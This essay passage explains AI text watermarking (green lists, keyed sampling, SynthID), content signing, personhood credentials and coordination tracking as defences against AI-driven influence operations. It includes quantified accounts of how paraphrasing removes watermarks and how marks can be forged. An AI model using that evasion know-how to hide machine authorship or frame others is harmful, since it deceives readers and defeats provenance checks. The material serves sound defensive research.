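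The software favours green tokens by adding a constant δ to each one's score before turning scores into probabilities. With δ = 2, this multiplies every green token's weight by e², or about 7.4. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance of being the next word, and only "grey" is green. The probability of "grey" rises to 88%.

To test a text, the detector uses the key to reconstruct each split and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. In unmarked text the count follows a binomial distribution, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains, just like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, give the test as

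*z* = (*H* − γ*n*) / √(*n*γ(1 − γ)),

where *n* is the number of tokens, *H* the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The score *z* measures how many standard deviations the count lies above what luck would produce on average.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 130, *z* is 30/7.07 = 4.2, and by the normal approximation about 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A post of 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, should have about 20 green ones, with a standard deviation of 3.16. If it has 26, *z* is only 1.9, which about 3 in 100 unmarked posts would reach. Both texts are 65% green, but the shorter one has too few tokens to provide enough evidence of a watermark.

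| Tokens | Green tokens (65%) | *z* | Chance of such a score without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | about 3 in 100 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | about 1 in 700 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |

The 40-token post would need 33 green tokens to reach a *z* of 4. Investigators who suspect that several posts come from the same operation can add up the counts, and five such posts with 26 green tokens each give the same 130 out of 200. They have to choose the posts before testing them, because picking the greenest posts from a large forum will produce a high score by luck.

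The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, like separate coin tosses. Repeating a slogan twenty times also repeats its green and red tokens, so a well-designed detector counts the slogan only once.

### Aaronson's keyed randomness

Green lists change the model's probabilities, and a strong enough boost will make the prose worse. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a watermark that leaves the probabilities unchanged. The software samples each word using numbers computed from the key and the preceding words, instead of ordinary random numbers.

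Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable and the game is the same for the players, but someone who knows pi could tell from a record of the moves that they came from its digits.

In Aaronson's method, each candidate token *v* gets a keyed number *r*ᵥ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

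*r*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ),

where *p*ᵥ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software writes "grey". In a different context, or with a different key, the numbers would be different, and over many contexts "overcast" would win 60% of the time, exactly as the model intended.

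The detector looks up the keyed number, *r*, of each token in the text. In human text these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in marked text they tend to be high because the generator favours tokens with high numbers. A common score is the sum of −ln(1 − *r*) over all the tokens. In unmarked text this score averages 1 per token and has a known distribution, so the tester can again calculate a false positive rate.

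One drawback of the method is that the key and the context together determine the next word, so a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer. Later designs try to restore some of the lost variety.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues illustrate it with three rounds. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens to derive three scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. It then draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. In the first round, it pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair that scores higher under the first function, breaking ties at random. It does the same with the remaining four under the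 second function and the last two under the third, and the winner becomes the next token.

The researchers generally used 30 rounds. Running the tournament in full would take more than a billion draws per token, so the software can instead compute its outcome directly from the probabilities. To test a text, the detector averages the scores of all the text's tokens under all the functions. Unmarked text should average about one half, and marked text more.

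Dathathri and colleagues prove that a tournament with two competitors in each match leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over the random seeds. Using more than two makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text. The provider can choose either setting, though a service that competes for users has a reason to prefer two competitors.

### Why facts and code carry less of a mark

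All of these methods work only where the model has a real choice of words. Researchers measure this choice by its entropy, which is zero if one word is certain and high if many words are about equally likely. Anthropic notes that only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". A green list would make almost no difference here. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99.9% and happens to be red, a boost of δ = 2 for every green alternative lowers that probability only to about 99.3%.

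The tournament has the same limit, and Delbianco and colleagues give a formula for its first round. Let *C* be the chance that two candidates drawn from the model are the same word. If they are the same, the match changes nothing and the winner scores 1 half the time. If they are different, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, which makes three times in four. Together,

chance that the winner scores 1 = 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4.

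For two equally likely words this is 62.5%. For two words with probabilities of 99% and 1% it is 50.5%, barely above chance. The amount of text needed to detect a signal is inversely proportional to the square of the signal's size, so text made up of 99-to-1 choices would have to be more than 600 times as long as text made up of even ones.

Computer code is often this predictable, because a wrong symbol would break the program, although comments leave some freedom. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model's watermark, likewise finds that the watermark has no room to shift a near-certain choice. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods at three levels of entropy, and none performed consistently across all three levels.

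Political argument is better suited to watermarking because there are many ways to phrase an opinion. Quotations and statistics leave little choice of wording, however, and most of the Zurich accounts' comments cited outside sources. Better models are also a problem for watermarks, though for a different reason than for classifiers. Dathathri and colleagues observe that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, and in models trained on human ratings of their answers. A future model might therefore leave less room for a watermark in every sentence, whether or not its prose resembled a person's.

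### Detection rates for textGrain and SynthID-Text

In the largest published test of SynthID-Text, Google measured quality by serving marked and unmarked answers to Gemini users and comparing the ratings on nearly 20 million responses. According to Anthropic's summary, there was no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Human raters who saw marked and unmarked answers side by side also noticed no difference in quality. This is good evidence that a provider can mark text without annoying its users, but the test didn't measure how often a detector would recognise the text after someone had posted it elsewhere.

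OpenAI has published detection figures for textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026. The design combines green lists with keyed randomness. Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, explained the idea to the Chinese science reporter 樊晓丽 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model would finish "The weather today is very" with "warm" or "cold", each half the time. Half of all possible keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%. With any one key, the choice between the two words is still random, but its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the watermark uses up about 12% of the randomness. TextGrain lets the provider limit this share.

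Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector recognised roughly 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". In a separate test on 400-token texts, the rate was 92% before editing, 66% after 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after 25% were replaced. OpenAI says textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

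In July, Tamim and Khan (2026) obtained much worse results in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*. They asked whether a watermark would stand up as evidence in an American federal court, and tested three methods: Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green lists, a variant called Unigram that uses a single fixed green list, and SynthID-Text. They generated 30 marked texts with each method, and the detectors failed to recognise 21, 25 and 24 of them, respectively, before any alteration. Paraphrasing the recognised texts removed the mark in all 141 attempts for the two green-list methods and in 58 of 59 attempts for SynthID-Text.

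These 200 attempts came from only 20 original texts, because the detectors had recognised no others. Tamim and Khan used the research versions of the methods in an open-source toolkit, with fairly small models, and did not test Google's own system. The SynthID detector flagged a text only if its average score was clear of one half by more than 0.03, and it returned "uncertain" in all 24 of its misses. A benchmark by Liang and colleagues, which Tamim and Khan summarise, had found the watermark in 99.8% of unaltered SynthID texts. The wide gap between the two results suggests that the settings matter as much as the method.

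Neither green-list detector flagged any of 237 paraphrased human texts, but the SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184, or 5.4%. At least some of these errors probably occurred because the detector used the same margin of 0.03 for texts of every length, and a short text is much more likely than a long one to exceed that margin by chance. The errors also bear on the supporters' case, because being able to calculate a watermark's false positive rate helps testers only if they set the threshold accordingly.

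### What survives rewriting

Replacing one word can damage more of the mark than that word. If the detector hashes the four preceding tokens to score each new one, a changed token spoils its own score and the next four as well. Delbianco and colleagues work out what survives if an editor without the key replaces each token independently with probability *e* and the hash covers *h* preceding tokens:

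surviving share = (1 − *e*)^(*h* + 1).

With *h* = 4, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the scores intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. The detector can't distinguish the intact scores from the spoiled ones, so the spoiled ones dilute the rest. To reach the same certainty, it needs about 3 times as much text (1/0.59²) after the lighter edit and about 18 times as much after the heavier one. Delbianco and colleagues note that counting only the surviving tokens, without allowing for this dilution, overestimates how much editing a mark can tolerate by a factor of nearly two. OpenAI's fall from 92% to 66% and then 17% is roughly what this model would give for a hash of two or three tokens.

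TextGrain may be more fragile than it needs to be. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study long texts of *n* tokens in which only a share *n*^(−*p*) of positions still carries the mark and the model's uncertainty about each word is of the order of *n*^(−*q*). Larger values of *p* mean heavier editing, and larger values of *q* mean more predictable text. In its basic form, textGrain is detectable only if *p* + *q* is below 1/2, whereas Aaronson's method is detectable if 2*p* + *q* is below 1. If *q* is 1/4, textGrain is detectable for *p* up to 1/4 and Aaronson's method for *p* up to 3/8. The two limits coincide when *q* is zero, so the disadvantage affects predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute it to textGrain's particular construction, and give an example of another design that preserves just as much randomness and is still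 detectable where textGrain isn't. These results concern very long texts and don't translate directly into detection rates for a comment.

Supporters have evidence that a watermark can survive rewriting if the text is long enough. In experiments with green-list watermarks, people paraphrased marked texts heavily, and the detector still recognised them but needed 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrases tend to keep short runs of the original words, and a long enough text contains enough of these to reveal the watermark. But a capable model rewrites more thoroughly. In Liang and colleagues' benchmark, moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID-Text to about 50%, and a single paraphrase by ChatGPT cut detection to below 30% for every method.

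If the green list never changes, as in Unigram, each edit can alter the score by only a limited amount. Zhao and colleagues used this to prove that, for text with enough entropy, the number of edits needed to escape detection grows in proportion to the text's length. In the earlier example of a text with 130 green tokens out of 200, someone who knew the list would have to change at least 14 tokens to get below a 1% threshold. With 520 green tokens out of 800, they would have to change at least 88. An editor who doesn't know the list has to change more, because some replacements will also be green.

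Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that no watermark can withstand an attacker who can judge a text's quality and keep altering it without making it worse. Delbianco and colleagues stress that this doesn't make every deployed watermark useless, because real attackers may lack those abilities. Removing a watermark must lower the text's quality only if the attacker runs out of equally good ways to say the same thing. Watermarking relies on those same alternatives, so the text with the most room for a watermark is also the easiest to reword.

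Some researchers therefore attach the mark to the meaning of a sentence. A separate model turns each sentence into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and the key selects certain regions of that space. The language model redrafts a sentence until it falls in a selected region. A reworded sentence usually stays near the original, so the mark is more likely to survive. Diaa and colleagues tested four such schemes at a 5% false positive rate. Their strongest attack without access to the key removed the mark from between 33% and 48% of documents while preserving at least 90% of the content. It removed the mark from 11% of documents under their own improved design, though that design slightly lowered the quality of the marked text. When they gave the attacker the detector and its key, the most persistent version of the attack got 85% of documents past the detector, but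 fewer than half of those kept enough of their content. Sentence-level marks do little for short posts, which may have only two or three sentences.

Diaa and colleagues limited their attackers to weaker models than the provider's, reasoning that someone with an equally good model could simply write the text with it. A covert persuader with a good open-weight model could do this. Designers have tried building the watermark into a model's parameters, where a user can't just switch it off. In tests of one design, an attacker had to reduce the quality of the text to 0 out of 100 to bring detection down to 50%. The developer of an open-weight model still has to choose to include such a watermark.

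### Forged marks

A watermark that survives editing can also be used for forgery. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, points out that someone can change what a marked text says while leaving enough of the mark to detect. The altered text, including any lie or threat the editor has added, then appears to come from the provider's model. Puccetti finds that marks nobody can forge, such as cryptographically signed metadata, are easy to remove. Combining a signature with a watermark doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can remove the signature and then edit the watermarked text.

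Forgery weakens the claim about false positives. The calculation in the green-list example gives the chance that an unmarked text would match the key by luck, but it doesn't cover deliberate imitation. A forged mark could make a real campaigner's letter look machine-written. Tamim and Khan add that a model trained on another model's marked output may inherit traces of the mark. A company's watermark in a set of posts could therefore mean that the company's model wrote them, that a different model trained on its output did, or that someone forged the mark to implicate the company.

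### What a mark proves about edited and translated text

Even a genuine mark shows only that a particular provider's model chose a good part of the wording. If someone writes a political essay in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation will carry a watermark because, as Anthropic explains, Claude chooses every word. When the model corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the detector may miss the few corrections. But Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text may test positive even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it.

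Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Pangram's newer detectors are designed to estimate how much a model contributed. A watermark score can't provide that estimate, because a weak score could result from light editing by the model, heavy editing by a person afterwards, or a predictable subject.

A negative result is even less informative. Delbianco and colleagues note that the text could be human writing, output from another company's model, output that the provider didn't mark, or text from which someone has removed the mark. They recommend that detectors report "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", with separate limits on how often they may wrongly attribute a text to the provider and how often they may wrongly rule the provider out. In their simulation, texts of around 200 tokens could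 be too short for a firm answer after ordinary editing. The EU's code of practice asks providers to mark texts above that length. Li told 樊晓丽 that textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy and paste a model's output unchanged, and that a positive result should be a lead for further checking.

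## The case for signed content and proof of personhood

Classifiers and watermark tests fail whenever a covert persuader hides the signs that a machine wrote the text. Supporters of signed content would instead have honest sources prove who they are, and have platforms and readers give less weight to everything else. A persuader would then have to forge a proof. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why better AI shouldn't make that forgery easier. AI systems cannot pass as human in person, and they cannot break state-of-the-art cryptography.

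The claim about cryptography is an assumption about mathematics. People or AI systems could find a new method that breaks a particular signature scheme, and its users would then have to switch to longer keys or another scheme. But making machine text more human-like, which makes it harder for a classifier to detect, doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

### How a digital signature works

Each signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can look up. To sign a text, software puts it through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size, called a hash. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different hash. The software then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.

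RSA, an old and still common scheme, works like this with toy numbers. The public key is the number 33 with the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. If the text's hash is 4, the signer computes

4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The signature is 16. A reader who has the text, the signature and the public key computes

16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4,

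and compares this with the hash of the text as it arrived. If someone has altered the text so that its hash is now 9, the numbers differ and the check fails. To sign a new text, a forger would need the exponent 7, which is easy to work out for anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11. Current RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, far too large to factor by any known method.

A successful check proves that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this text, but it doesn't identify the holder. For that, the reader relies on a certificate, a statement that the key belongs to a particular company or broadcaster, signed by an organisation the reader's software already trusts.

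### What a Content Credential records

Content Credentials are an open standard for signing media in this way. They come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signed record, called a manifest, is made up of statements called assertions. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), includes standard assertions for the actions performed on a file, the earlier material used in it and the time of signing. Another assertion holds a hash of the content, which ties the manifest to one file. The hash excludes the manifest's own bytes, but changing the content it covers breaks the match.

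IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, explains in its guide for publishers that the camera or editing program signs the manifest, and the publisher uses its own certificate to sign an additional statement of identity. A publisher's certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a year. The manifest can declare that AI made the content. The software that reads the manifest shows what the signer declared and whether anyone has tampered with the content since, but it doesn't check whether the declaration is true.

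### Why text is harder to sign than images

An image file can carry its manifest inside it, but someone who copies a paragraph from a news site into a forum copies only the characters, not the manifest. Images can also lose their manifests. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing and screenshots among the causes, and IPTC notes that LinkedIn shows a credential symbol on signed images but strips the manifest from the image it displays.

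C2PA (2026) announced in February that version 2.3 of its standard covers plain text documents. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists version 2.4's three methods for embedding a manifest in text. The manifest goes into the page's code on a web page, into a comment in source code and similar files, and into invisible characters in plain text.

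The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode includes 256 variation selectors, which choose between forms of the preceding character and display nothing themselves. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. The software writes the manifest as a string of selectors at the end of the text. To check the text, a program removes the string, converts accented letters to a standard form and hashes what remains (*c2pa_unstructured_text*).

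Encypher, which sells signing services, says the hidden manifest survives copying and pasting. This can be true only if the reader copies the whole text and doesn't change it, because a quotation from the middle omits the manifest and any edit breaks the hash. A manifest as large as the one in the specification's example would also add more than 4,200 invisible characters to a comment that might have 200 visible ones. The specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, though they accept that it is unlikely to interfere with search or display.

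Signed text is still rarer than signed pictures and video. IPTC's list of public implementations in July 2026 includes the daily news video of France Télévisions, several cameras, LinkedIn and TikTok, but no signed text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude attaches Content Credentials to files such as images and uses a watermark for text.

WordPress, the widely used publishing software, is an example of how far signed text has progressed. In March 2026 Encypher's chief executive, writing as erik-sv (2026), proposed in *feat: Content Provenance experiment* that WordPress sign posts automatically. A reviewer passed on an AI tool's finding that the "verified" badge checked only whether the text matched a stored hash, not whether the signature was valid, so a forger could have obtained the badge without a key. A later version added a signature check, but the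 proposal was still open in May. WordPress' *What’s new in AI 1.5.0 (29 OCTOBER 2026)?* (2026) announced an experiment that detects Content Credentials in uploaded images.

IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be a warning in itself. That would take very wide adoption. If *c* is the share of posts that are covert persuasion, none of them signed, and *s* is the share of honest posts that carry a signature, then

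chance that an unsigned post is covert = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)).

When *c* is 5% and *s* is 1%, the chance that an unsigned post is covert is still about 5%, so a missing signature gives the reader almost no information. When *s* is 90%, the chance rises to 34%, but about two-thirds of unsigned posts would still be honest.

### What a signature vouches for

A signature identifies who vouches for a text, not who or what wrote it, so a newspaper can sign an article that a model drafted. A propagandist with a registered company may be able to get a certificate, and IPTC's list of verified news publishers is not a judgement of the quality or truth of what they publish.

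Supporters reply that readers need a source to vouch for what they read. A source that signs an article can't later deny having published it, so it puts its reputation at risk, and an influence operation can't pass off an invented article as the BBC's to anyone who checks. This works well for news but poorly for forums. The Zurich accounts on Reddit posed as ordinary strangers, who have no certificate and whose names would mean nothing to other members. A forum can more usefully ask strangers for evidence that they are real people and that none of them is running many accounts.

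### Personhood credentials

Adler and 31 colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations propose a credential that shows only that its holder is a person. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. They want several issuers so that nobody depends on a single institution, which means a person could hold a few credentials but not thousands. Services must not be able to trace the holder, even if they combine their records with the issuer's.

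These two demands seem to conflict, since a service has to recognise someone who signs up twice without knowing who it is. Adler and colleagues leave the design open, but one common approach has two stages:

1. To enrol, a person shows the issuer some evidence with an offline component, such as a passport. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it in disguised form without seeing it.
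2. To join a service, the phone hashes the secret together with the service's name, which gives a pseudonym. It sends this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the pseudonym comes from a secret that a recognised issuer has signed.

A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given service, so the service can refuse them a second account or keep them out after a ban. They get a different pseudonym at another service, and nobody without the secret can link the two. The credential does not prevent other forms of tracking, such as through the person's browser.

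Related systems already exist. The largest that Adler and colleagues mention is Worldcoin, which scans people's irises and announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and the government of British Columbia issues a similar credential. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether these systems meet both of their requirements. The first two people listed on their paper worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind Worldcoin, though the group says it endorses no particular system.

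### An operator with 10,000 fake accounts

Suppose a platform has 90,000 honest accounts and an operator adds 10,000 fake ones (all the numbers here are invented). If every account has equal reach, the operator supplies 10% of what users see. The platform then gives credentialed accounts ten times the reach of others and allows one such account per credential. The operator has 20 staff and the platform accepts three issuers, so the staff can obtain at most 60 credentials. If 60% of honest users get one,

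operator's share = (60 × 10 + 9,940) / (60 × 10 + 9,940 + 54,000 × 10 + 36,000) = 1.8%.

| Honest users with credentials | Operator's credentials | Operator's share of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | none | 10% |
| 60% | 60 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 60 | 7.5% |
| 60% | 6,000 | 10% |
| 60% | 10,000 | 14.8% |

The scheme does little if few honest users take part. It backfires if the operator's accounts hold credentials at a higher rate than honest ones, because the platform then boosts the fake accounts.

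When proof of personhood works, it also limits a tactic that wording-based detectors can't detect. Adler and colleagues describe fake accounts that only repost what real people have written. The reposts contain no machine text, but they still make an opinion look more popular than it is.

### Rented, stolen and fraudulent credentials

To reach the bottom rows of the table, an operator would have to rent, buy or steal thousands of credentials. Similar markets already exist. People solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for a fraction of a cent each, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

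They would respond by making each credential less useful to anyone but its owner. If a credential opens only one account per service, an operator needs another credential for every fake account there. If it expires quickly or requires regular re-authentication, the operator has to keep going back to the owner. A ban makes the credential useless on that service for the owner too, which gives the owner a reason not to rent it out. However, an issuer that replaces lost credentials quickly helps victims of theft but also lets people sell a credential and get another.

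These measures raise the price of a fake account from almost nothing to whatever people will accept for their credentials. This should deter spammers more than governments. A government may also be an issuer, and Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials. They mainly propose outside audits as a remedy. A platform can also stop accepting credentials from an issuer it distrusts, but this would cut off the honest people who hold them.

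### People without documents or with reason to stay anonymous

In the example, the 36,000 honest users without credentials go from 36% of the platform's reach to 6%. The platform treats them exactly like unverified fakes. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may also struggle to get or keep a credential.

Supporters answer that issuers need not rely on government documents, and that credentials should be optional and unlock extra features rather than basic access. They add that a well-designed credential could reach some of the 3.3 billion people without an official digital identity. But making credentials optional helps less than it seems to. They are optional in the example, and users without them still lose most of their audience.

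A credential might expose dissidents who use it. Unlinkable pseudonyms address this risk, and protect dissidents better than the real-name checks that platforms might otherwise adopt. But they don't help someone who can't get a credential, and Adler and colleagues accept that a hostile government might suppress dissent by restricting access. People may also stay silent because they don't believe the promise of privacy, which few of them could check.

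A news organisation can sign content on behalf of a writer who holds no credential. IPTC describes how the writer can prove their identity privately to the organisation, which then removes the original metadata and signs the material in its own name. This protects a source whom a newsroom trusts, but it doesn't help someone who wants to argue on a forum.

### Verified people who post machine text

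A person can obtain a credential honestly and then hand the account to a language model. Adler and colleagues concede this but argue that one account can do less harm than many because it can't simulate a crowd of independent supporters.

The Zurich experiment suggests that the reply is only partly right. Its accounts together posted roughly 15 comments a day, which a single verified account could have managed. Each comment was an argument with one person and did not need support from other accounts. A single account would have been easier to expose, since anyone reading its history would have found all the invented identities together, but an operator could avoid that problem by keeping to one biography.

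Platforms could ban verified users from handing their accounts to AI. The credential can't enforce this ban, because it shows only that a person signed up. Adler and colleagues say platforms would have to look for signs of automation in the account's behavior, such as activity at all hours of the day.

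## The case for tracking accounts and coordination

Supporters of account tracking think investigators should start with the traces an account leaves regardless of who wrote its words, such as posting at all hours. They reason that the harm in an influence operation comes from a group posing as independent voices. The group has to open accounts, register websites, schedule posts and pay people, whether it generates its text, copies it or writes it by hand. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) add in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that a platform can look for fake, coordinated accounts without ruling on which opinions are true.

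### Signs that accounts are working together

Investigators look for coincidences that independent people would rarely produce. A batch of accounts with the same creation date suggests that one person opened them all, and fake news sites may share a server, a template or a registration date. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, reports that researchers at Clemson University connected DC Weekly, a known disinformation site, to newly registered domains that imitated defunct American newspapers. Timing can also reveal coordination. TechNadu's *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* reproduces an example from Insikt Group, Recorded Future's research team, in which two influencers promoted the same articles with identical scripts within 20 minutes of each other.

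A single coincidence proves little, since every news channel posts about an earthquake within the hour. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, a study of channels on the messaging platform Telegram, therefore correct for how much each channel publishes. If channels *i* and *j* have *c* matching pairs of posts and publish *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ original posts in all, the strength of the tie between them is

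*w* = *c* / √(*n*ᵢ × *n*ⱼ).

In an invented example, two large news channels with 2,000 posts each and 40 matches have a tie of 0.02, while two small campaign channels with 150 posts each and 30 matches have a tie of 0.2, ten times as strong. A channel's suspicion score is the sum of its five strongest ties. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis first tried raw counts, large ordinary channels came out as more suspicious than the campaign. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) combines several kinds of tie, such as shared hashtags, interactions and shared content, so weak evidence of each kind can add up.

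Even a strong tie between accounts shows only that they act together. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not all coordination comes from manipulation. For example, a trade union may ask its members to post the same message on the same morning. Investigators still need evidence of deception, such as invented identities or a hidden owner.

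### Five ways to discover that an operation uses AI

The Lawfare article *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes five ways to find out whether coordinated accounts are using a language model.

People can look for chatbot messages that operators posted by mistake. In April 2023 an anonymous researcher found thousands of Twitter accounts that had posted a chatbot's refusal to write offensive content. Such mistakes identify only the most careless operators. Automated detectors and watermarks can catch less obvious machine text, but a propagandist can evade them by paraphrasing the text or running a private model.

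Investigators can also go to the propagandists themselves. Journalists have got inside troll farms by answering their job advertisements, and researchers have interviewed people who worked on propaganda. A credible insider can also say that an operation does not use AI, which is much stronger evidence than a detector's failure to flag anything. But this work can be dangerous, and it reaches few operations. Intelligence agencies can hack into an operator's systems, which the operator can't avoid by switching models. However, the agencies won't catch or disclose every campaign, and they face tighter limits at home.

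The company that runs a model can also monitor its own users. It might notice an account generating large numbers of political messages in a short time. It can also search its logs for the text of posts from a network that a platform has removed. A match is far better evidence than a classifier's score, because the company can see the account, the prompt and the answer. The search works only if the company has kept the logs and the network's operator has not changed the text too much.

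### What exposed the Russian and Iranian fronts

Provider logs were central to the two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026. In the Russian case, operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, with an invented leader named Mia Clark. They used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence*, says the reports discussed wage scales, hiring and firing, so OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the centre. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, nobody had previously attributed the campaigns to Russia.

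A text detector would have missed much of this operation. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. But the operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaks and script fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed Bolivian water company employee announced that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

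The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. A detector might have flagged the polished articles, but the false bylines made them deceptive.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale of impact, where few operations score above 2. The Iranian articles reached outlets with substantial audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the generated comments drew few likes or replies. This fits what OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told NPR (carried by Michigan Public, 2024), that AI helps operators produce and translate text, but their main problem is getting it in front of people in a credible way. Supporters of account tracking would add that operators need front organisations,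 aged accounts and contacts to do this, all of which leave traces.

### Cases in which the text gave something away

Machine text did provide the first lead in an operation that OpenAI exposed two months earlier. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI did not need to judge the posts by their wording, because its own models had written them. The posts promoted the institute's website, whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles under the names of the site's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A detector run on the website would mostly have examined genuine academic prose.

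Outside researchers can't search an AI provider's logs, but they have sometimes found the operators' instructions to the model in the published text. *Generative propaganda*, a peer-reviewed study by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), examines DC Weekly, a site that the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. The site invented journalists and helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Members of the US Congress repeated the story.

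Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One of the first new articles carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained notes about the slant the operators had asked for, such as cynicism about NATO. After this change, searching for copied sentences no longer revealed the sources, but searching for the reused pictures still did.

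Wack and colleagues used this switch to measure AI's effect on the operation. They examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site covered a wider range of topics and produced 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period beforehand, though other changes at the site could explain part of the rise. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets persuaded readers, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. After they were exposed, the operators quickly set up similar sites under new names.

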